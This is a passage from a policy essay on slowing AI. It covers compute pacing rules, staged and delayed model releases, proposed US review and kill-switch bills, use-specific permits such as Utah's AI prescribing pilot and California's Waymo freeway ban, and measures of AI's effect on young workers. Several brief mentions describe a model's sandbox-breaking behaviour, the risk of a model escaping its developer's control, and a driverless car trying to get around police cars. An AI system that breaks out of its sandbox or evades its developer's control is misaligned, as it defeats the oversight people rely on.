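Lifland and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They estimate the United States' current lead over China at 4 to 8 months and think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China got close. By their estimates, one country slowing down alone can gain at most a year or so of extra time, whereas an international agreement might gain years or even decades.

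Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards against distillation have cut the data distillers can collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would also slow China less. ChinaTalk doubts that it will last, because resellers get around access restrictions, and users can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes even when its reasoning is hidden.

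Model theft could matter more than any of this. Lifland and colleagues believe American companies are far from being able to protect their models from a foreign government. If so, racing ahead might give China a superhuman model soon after America had one, and a company that slowed down while improving its security could end up with a larger lead.

### Stored-up compute and political misuse

Companies would probably keep buying chips during a slowdown. If the rule then lapsed, they could move those chips into research all at once. The company that had cut its capability research from 64% of its compute to an effective 10% could increase it 6.4-fold almost overnight, and by more if it had bought new chips. The surge might be more dangerous than steady progress would have been.

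Lifland and colleagues worry most about this danger in international agreements, which could last long enough for a huge stock of chips to build up. In an earlier proposal, they suggested "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard. They worry less about domestic pacing because it wouldn't last as long. A government could also reduce the danger by relaxing the limits gradually, unless the rule ended suddenly, for example because a court struck it down.

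Political misuse is harder to guard against. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. This suspicion is reasonable when the chief executive of a leading company asks for limits on the whole industry. An agreement between companies to slow down could also conflict with competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support.

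Setting the same compute share for every company would leave little room for favouritism. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but an auditor with access to the company's computers would have a good chance of finding the violation. Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

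The Institute for Progress thinks the evidence justifies preparing to slow down but isn't sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harms. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five conditions for any intervention. It should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should have only minor downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. It shouldn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

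The 70% and 25% shares do well on the second condition because they push companies to serve customers, but they would be very expensive if the danger proved small. The nine-month rule would be less expensive in that case, since it costs companies little unless AI is speeding up research a lot. A general cap on training compute would restrict harmless models along with dangerous ones.

If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first define the level of automated research likely to pose severe risks. Once companies passed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. For now, Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and Congress to require disclosure of how companies manage the risks. Lifland and colleagues would go further and start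 trying out pacing rules, beginning with a requirement to spend 5–20% of compute on published safety research.

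## Limiting how fast AI is released and adopted

A government that can't or won't slow the development of frontier models can still gain time by limiting how fast companies release them or how fast people and firms adopt them. A model can do less damage when a hundred testers use it than when a billion people do. Limits on adoption can also cover products that are far from the frontier, such as driverless cars and medical software.

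### Measuring deployment speed

One measure of release speed is the time from the end of training to release, which Fist and Khan put at weeks to months for the leading companies. It suits a legal limit because days are easy to count, but the law would have to define when training ends, which is difficult because developers keep adjusting a model until release and often afterwards.

The number of users shows how widely a model has spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in a year, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). These figures come too late for deciding how a company should release a new model, and nobody can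 count the users of a model that people download and run themselves.

Surveys can measure the share of firms that use AI or the share of tasks done with it. The share of firms is a crude measure because it counts a bank where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated its lending. The share of tasks is better, but heavy use doesn't always have large effects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

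A regulator can also measure who may use a system at each stage, for what, and with how much supervision. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's November model blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. The company had let users do more, even if the number of users had not changed.

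### What three economic models assume

Slower adoption is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as people learning whether the technology is harmful. Economists recommend different speeds largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn this.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning comes with time. A new technology makes output grow faster in any industry that adopts it, but it may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their numerical example, the initial chance is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, so after *t* quiet years

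odds of a disaster = 0.25 × e^(−*t*/20)

The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. An industry should adopt the technology once a year's extra output is worth more than the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the industry can't switch back and by the damage if it can't. Industries with little potential for damage should therefore adopt it first.

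In the example, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and a disaster costs them one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster partly because of the model's assumption that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them.

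The 40-year figure depends heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If the average wait were 2 years instead of 20, 2 years without a disaster would be as reassuring as 20 are in the example. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. They made this assumption mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn.

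Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite: harm shows up only through use. There are two periods, and the chance of spotting a harm in the first equals the share of society that has adopted the technology. If the initial chance of harm is *μ* and a share *x* adopts, then after a first period with no sign of harm

chance of harm = *μ*(1 − *x*) / (*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*)

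If the initial chance of harm, *μ*, is 10%, a trial covering a tenth of society lowers it only to 9.1%, while one covering half lowers it to 5.3%.

If society can withdraw the technology, the need to learn whether it is harmful favours adopting it early. Suppose the technology brings benefits of 10 per period but also does damage of 40 per period if it is harmful. Without learning, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, that threshold rises to 40%, where the expected loss of 6 in the first period equals the expected gain of 6 in the second. If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimist more cautious, since waiting for evidence avoids being stuck with a harmful technology. A pessimist who would otherwise reject the technology may try a little of it.

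Gans calls learning about a technology without putting it into use "lab learning" and expects it to work where the laboratory resembles the real world, as with medicines and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot answers exam questions correctly, but not whether pupils who have it stop studying.

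*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't reverse the decision. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffers less if it turns out badly. In each period, the regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose itself given its current evidence, and it revises the cap as new evidence arrives. The firm may scale up to the cap without penalty but no further.

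Within the model, this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's. A firm with no private information goes up to the cap, which is where the regulator would have gone anyway. A firm stays below the cap because waiting might save it from a bad outcome, and society benefits from that caution because it would suffer at least as much from the same outcome. The drawback is that a firm with private evidence of safety can't exceed the cap unless it convinces the regulator.

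Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the revisable cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later. That matters in AI, where companies have seen several promised rules change. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and work out the best path from its own evidence, which would be very hard for a general-purpose model. Another policy might also do better on average, since the guarantee concerns only the worst case.

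### A two-year example

An invented example shows how much the type of learning matters. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, full adoption is worth 10 a year for two years. If it is harmful, full adoption brings no benefit and does irreversible damage of 150. Partial adoption reduces the benefit and the damage proportionally.

Adopting the technology fully and immediately is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3. If society can learn whether the technology is safe during a year's delay, it can then adopt only a safe one, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If society can learn this only by using the technology, full adoption in the second year is worth 9 − 15 = −6, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never adopting.

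Now suppose that 10% of society adopts the technology first, and that this trial always reveals whether it is harmful. If the technology is safe, society gains 1 in the first year and 10 in the second. If it is harmful, the damage is 15. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 15 = 8.4.

| Plan | Value if a year's delay reveals the truth | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption now | 3 | 3 |
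| Wait a year, then decide | 9 | 0 |
| 10% adoption first, then decide | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Someone who doesn't know how the harm would come to light should therefore prefer the trial, which is nearly as good as waiting in one case and far better in the other. An equally informative but smaller trial would be better still, because each extra percentage point of adoption in the first year lowers the value by 0.06.

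But a small trial may miss the harm. In Gans's model, a 10% trial would detect it only 10% of the time. Moving to full adoption after a first year with no detected harm would then be worth −3.75, and staying at 10% adoption would be worth only 0.3, so immediate full adoption would be better than either. A 10% trial is better than immediate full adoption only if it detects a harm more than 60% of the time.

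The best option also changes if the harm is reversible or less likely. If the technology caused 75 in damage a year and withdrawing it after the first year prevented the rest, immediate full adoption would be worth 10.5, more than waiting or a trial. If the damage were irreversible but the chance of harm were 5% instead of 10%, full adoption would be worth 11.5 and waiting at most 9.5. Few people could confidently tell a 5% risk from a 10% one, so a regulator should put more effort into making trials informative and harms reversible than into calculating an ideal speed.

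### Releasing a model in stages

Developers already use staged release, in which a few people get a model first and others follow. Anthropic's November 2026 release divided access by permission. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards. If someone asks Fable to write a software attack, the safeguards block the request and an older model answers instead. Organisations that want the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

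Business customers outside those programmes can still use Mythos within a product that scans code for weaknesses, according to Help Net Security. This allows access for a particular task instead of for a particular person, which gives defenders most of what they need while making the model harder to use against someone else's network.

A government can also control the stages of a release. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic said hours after OpenAI's announcement that the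 administration had approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model.

Release stages can be very short. In November, OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams because it considered general release too risky. Two weeks later, it put models with comparable abilities on general sale, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports. Two weeks may be long enough to fix the most urgent flaws the model finds, but many organisations take longer to install an update.

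What a developer learns from a release stage also depends on who takes part. Vetted security teams will notice if a model makes mistakes, but they have little reason to try to misuse it, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence of what criminals will do. A developer can fill this gap by including outsiders whose job is to attack the safeguards. It should also state in advance which results would delay the next stage, because otherwise the release may proceed on schedule whatever the results.

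### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period is simpler, since everyone knows when it ends. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary version for models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release schedules.

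The number was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The two-year example allows a rough comparison. Each day of delay loses a little of the benefit, while discovering a harm in time saves 150. A 14-day delay is worthwhile if it has at least a 2% chance of exposing a harmful technology, and the chance must be at least 5% for a 30-day delay and 15% for a 90-day one. Extending the wait from 30 days to 90 makes sense only if the extra 60 days raise the chance by at least about 10 percentage points.

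Testing for a cyberattack ability might well take more than 14 days, but even 90 days of government testing wouldn't reveal a harm that comes from millions of people relying on a model. Waiting can still help with known harms, because it gives people time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold when a technology becomes safer over time as well as better understood.

A fixed waiting period also applies equally to large advances and minor updates unless the law distinguishes between them. If a company updates its model every month, a 30-day wait for each update would keep the public always one version behind. Requiring the wait only for new products would let a company avoid it by making its biggest changes through updates.

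### Government review and the power to block a model

Delaying a release achieves more if someone examines the model in the meantime and can act on what they find. In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos raised concerns about cyberattacks, the Trump administration considered requiring clearance before release. National Law Review reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. But the order Trump signed in June ruled out using its framework for mandatory licensing.

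Ten days later, on 12 June, the government nonetheless ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, and Anthropic disabled both models. According to Anthropic, the government was worried that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the suspension to 30 June.

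The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described a 2018 export law as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. The department had often done this for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. Because the order was secret, other developers couldn't learn from it what would make their own models acceptable. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States now had the power to stop a frontier model, but no clear answer on who should decide or on what evidence.

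Proposals since then have differed widely on that question. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would eventually require the most capable models to go through evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

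Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's plan, that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months and each review takes 30 days. CAISI would have to run two or three reviews at once all year, and several companies releasing models in the same week could overwhelm it. If a missed deadline blocked the model instead of letting it through, understaffing would delay useful models. Legislators have to choose between risking unreviewed releases and risking these delays, or pay for enough staff to make both rare.

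Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) accepts that there should be some way to block or deter dangerous releases and sets out options. An agency could act when a developer skipped a required evaluation, when the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or when an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To limit abuse of this power, the law could bar the agency from relying on its own opinion of the risk, or require it to ask a court to impose any penalty.

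The bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October was narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law counts as catastrophic, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The "imminent" requirement could be hard to meet before release, when nobody outside the company has the model and any harm may still be months away.

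The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would make review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. The bill also covers models that a developer has substantially modified, which partly deals with the problem of updates.

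Other bills would go further. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill from Sanders and Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. People who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026).

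| Rule or proposal | Government review before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Nobody, under this order |
| OpenAI's plan | Compulsory, by CAISI | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None; independent evaluators assess models periodically | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory, by the NSA, for 30 to 60 days | The NSA, in effect, by making recommendations the developer hasn't met |
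| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | None; outside assessors examine the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | The Department of Homeland Security, in an emergency |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Compulsory approval | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

None of these bills is law. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess safety. Democrats will control the next Congress and want stricter rules, but Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), rules on frontier models have support in both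 parties, but their scope and timing are uncertain.

The government can also slow adoption through its own purchasing, without needing the power to block anything. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies not use frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. Private buyers could still use them, but few large developers would want to lose the government's business.

### Permits for particular uses

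A regulator can approve one use of AI at a time, which makes it much easier to say what a trial should show. Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Supervision loosens as the pilot treats more patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

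These stages depend on the number of patients, so the system gets more freedom only after physicians have reviewed more of its work. A 30-day trial would not guarantee this, because it might involve three patients or three thousand. In the first stage, a physician can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, whereas later reviews only find errors after they happen.

The number of patients limits which errors the pilot can detect. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the physician recognises every error. If the system makes a serious error once in 100 prescriptions, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and after 500 patients it is over 99%. If the error happens once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance is 10% after 100 patients and 39% after 500. This is probably good enough for acne creams, because most errors would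 be minor and a doctor could change the treatment. A regulator that used the same numbers for heart drugs would take a much greater risk.

A regulator can take back part of a permission, as California did with Waymo's driverless taxis. On 11 November 2026 the state barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway trips across the country but kept its cars on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

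The suspension was possible because Waymo still controls its cars and because freeways are easy to separate from city streets. Near misses prompted it, so the regulator didn't have to wait for someone to get hurt. The suspension is close to the revisable cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, except that the technology in their model can never be scaled back.

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend permits of this kind when a government can't set a separate tax for every industry. Their "regulatory sandbox" lets industries with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely and bans it in others until a set date. Without regulation, firms may adopt it in the wrong order as well as too fast. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation and have no reason to wait. Permits could also slow automation to protect workers, but that requires different evidence from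 what a safety trial provides.

Permits work less well for general-purpose models. Nobody can list everything people might do with Claude or ChatGPT the way Utah can list the treatments an AI system may prescribe. A sector regulator also has no reason to look at a model that no one in its sector has asked to use.

### What delay costs

Releasing a product slowly does harm if the product would have prevented deaths or raised incomes. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. A suspension that sends passengers back to human drivers could therefore lead to more injuries. However, an average over all of Waymo's driving doesn't show how well the cars handle freeway construction.

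The prospect of regulation can also do harm. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patents for medical implants fell by 35% once an extension of liability law became possible. He also points to evidence that AI makes workers more productive, particularly those with less skill or experience, so a delay may hurt the people who have the most to gain.

These drawbacks are a better reason for narrow rules than for no rules. A delay that applies only to new cyberattack abilities doesn't stop a clinic from using the rest of the model. Fable and Mythos divide the same system in roughly this way. Gans also recommends investing in ways to limit the damage, such as better cybersecurity, which would leave society with less to lose from releasing the technology early.

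### Open weights and private use

Nobody can recall open weights, so any review has to come before their release. But the White House's voluntary framework covers only closed models and explicitly avoids restricting open models that are already public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It makes sense not to restrict weights that anyone can already copy, but before release the developer can still keep them private. As the two-year example shows, an early check is more valuable when the harm is irreversible.

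A developer could release a model's weights openly only after people have used a closed version for several months. That would reveal some harms before the weights are out, though it wouldn't show what happens when users remove the safeguards. It also wouldn't bind foreign developers. If Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, and companies release many of them openly, restricting an American model gives defenders about half a year to prepare. OpenAI's restriction lasted only two weeks.

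Release rules also don't cover a developer's internal use of its models. A developer waiting for a reviewer can already use its new model for research, so the rules delay only the public's access. At the recent pace of progress, an extra 90 days before release would widen the gap between private and public models by about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Outside researchers, defenders and legislators would know less about the models used for the most important work.

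The timing matters because the danger from AI self-improvement comes largely from using a model to build its successors, which can begin long before any customer has access. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI was already using it internally before release, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which cites the model's safety documentation.

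Some of the American plans partly cover internal use. During the White House's 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. If those limits apply to the developer's own researchers, the review would also briefly pause internal deployment. But the administration encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and by then their researchers may have been using them for weeks. The June order against Anthropic also affected internal use, since it covered foreign employees, according to DW. Its purpose, however, was to keep the models from foreigners, not to slow research.

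OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations before release may not tell the government enough, and proposes regular outside assessments that also cover highly capable internal deployments and progress towards self-improvement. Anthropic would require a risk report at least every six months, covering internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. At the current speed of development, a company can train a model, use it to help build the next one and replace it within six months, so a regulator worried about self-improvement would need to hear about a new model when its developer starts using it.

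## Measuring who gains and who loses

Slowing a release can keep an unsafe model from the public, but it doesn't help a junior writer who loses work to a safe model. To measure distributional effects like this, officials could track labour's share of income, employment and pay by age and occupation, the concentration of revenue and compute among companies, access to the best models, and gaps between countries. Statistical agencies have published the first two for decades, but no comparable official series exists for concentration or access in AI.

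### Labour's share of income

The labour share is the percentage of income or output that workers receive as pay and benefits. One US measure divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total earned by workers, businesses and everyone else in the economy. This share fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A narrower measure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), covers businesses outside farming, which account for about three quarters of GDP. It was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

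Gross domestic income is about $33 trillion a year, so the fall in labour's share from its 1970 peak of about 58% is worth roughly $2.8 trillion a year. But the decline began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s, long before ChatGPT. Economists attribute it to cheaper computing, globalisation, the growth of a few very productive firms, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Some of it is accounting, because more partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their earnings as business profits.

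AI may still have contributed to the recent part of the fall. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis points out that AI can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do, so a computer science graduate might find a job but at a lower salary. AI can also reduce the labour share without affecting anyone's job. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 50. If chip companies then earn an extra 2 and pay 0.2 of it to their staff, the labour share drops from 50% to 49.2%, although no worker is poorer. Something like this is probably happening, since technology companies employ relatively few people and their share of S&P 500 earnings has grown. They now make about 30% of those earnings, up from less than 20% before the pandemic.

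### Linking a change to AI

To separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes, economists usually compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with occupations it could hardly affect. They sort occupations with an exposure index. For one French index, economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris had AI agents rate 16,740 work skills from 0 to 5 by how well generative AI could perform them alone. The economists then lowered the ratings for skills that need experience or human contact. On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, accounting staff score 99 and childminders 1, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*. Women hold 63% of the most exposed jobs, though they make up about half of all employees.

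Other indices use records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic's, for example, matches conversations with Claude to the tasks of each occupation and separates requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Neither kind of index is enough by itself to predict job losses, because if AI makes an exposed service much cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment grows.

The next step is to compare employment in the two groups before and after AI arrived. If *E* is employment in exposed occupations and *U* is employment in unexposed ones, then

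shortfall = 1 − (*E*₁/*E*₀) / (*U*₁/*U*₀)

where 0 marks the earlier date and 1 the later one. Suppose a country starts with 1,000 junior writers and 1,000 junior care assistants, and three years later it has 900 writers and 1,080 care assistants. The shortfall is 1 − 0.90/1.08, or 17%. If writers had kept pace there would be 1,080 of them, so 180 jobs are missing, even though the number of writers fell by only 100.

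This calculation assumes that the two groups would have grown equally without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If magazines were already losing readers and the number of writers would have grown by only 3%, AI accounts for 130 missing jobs. AI can also change the comparison group. If 40 people who couldn't find writing jobs became care assistants, care work would have grown by only 4% without them, and the true loss is 140 jobs. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, and whether older workers in the same occupations fell behind too, but they can't observe what would have happened without AI.

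### Young workers in three countries

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied this method to records from the American payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10), up from 15% in July 2025. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, though people sometimes mistake the 19% for that figure. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap between occupations.

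The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, and showed no clear pattern in those where people use it for help. This is consistent with AI being responsible. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The most exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they fell about 30 percentage points from their mid-2020 peak, and only the last 17 or so took them below their pre-pandemic level. Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation also halves the estimated effect since 2022, from 18 points to 9. Something else may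 be hurting graduates, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

The ADP sample isn't typical of the country either. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the difference was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points, so the finding is more convincing for office work than for the whole economy.

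The Banque de France and HEC Paris counted hires instead of jobs, using administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that, from November 2022 onwards, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. The gap between the two groups of occupations narrowed with age, from 20.8 percentage points to 3.8 among people over 50.

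A 28% fall in hiring isn't necessarily worse than an 11% fall in employment, because they measure different things. In the French data, the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% for young people in the most exposed occupations. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, and in a normal year 30 leave and 30 join. If hiring and departures fell by those percentages, about 23 would leave and 21 or 22 would join, so its young workforce would shrink by less than 2% in a year. The people affected would mostly be applicants who weren't hired, and they don't appear in the firm's employment figures.

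The French economists also compared the roughly 6,000 firms in their survey by AI use. The nearly 600 that used AI intensively had weaker hiring of young people than the others, but no statistically significant relative fall in total employment. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) notes the important limitation that the survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after hiring had begun to diverge. Firms that were already hiring fewer young people may have been keener to adopt AI.

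Statistics Canada analysed labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could replace people. The formula gives a shortfall of −14% for these rates, meaning that hiring held up better in the vulnerable jobs than in the comparison group. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have overhired.

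The age groups could explain part of the disagreement. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that Canada's recent weakness in youth employment is concentrated among teenagers. By mid-2026, more than 20% of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labour force were unemployed. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, where exposure to AI is low, so including them would lower employment in the Canadian comparison group. The American study starts at age 22 and the French one at 21. Canada also faced sharp changes in immigration and American tariffs, and French law makes it easier for firms to stop hiring than to dismiss workers.

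The results also depend on the starting date and the outcome measured. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had risen since 2019 in highly exposed occupations, mostly because unemployed people took longer to find work in them. This is closer to the American and French results, although that period includes three years before ChatGPT. Overall, young people in the United States and France are probably finding it harder to get into exposed office jobs. How much of this is due to AI remains uncertain, and none of the three main studies found widespread job losses.

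### Companies, countries and access

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares. If five developers hold 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the compute used for frontier AI, the index is 2,950. It would be 2,000 if they held equal shares and 10,000 if one company held everything. Applying the index to revenue is hard because a company like Google doesn't earn all its money from AI. Applying it to compute would require developers to report how many chips they control, and audited disclosures of the kind proposed for pacing could supply this. Many developers rent their chips, and those with none of their own depend on a supplier that may also be a competitor, so a regulator should calculate the index once by owner and once by user.

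Access to the best models has at least two parts: how long the public waits for a model that its developer is already using, and who gets it earlier or with fewer restrictions. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers, for example, a useful measure of access would have been the number of approved organisations by country and size. The total number of ChatGPT users would not have shown who could use the model.

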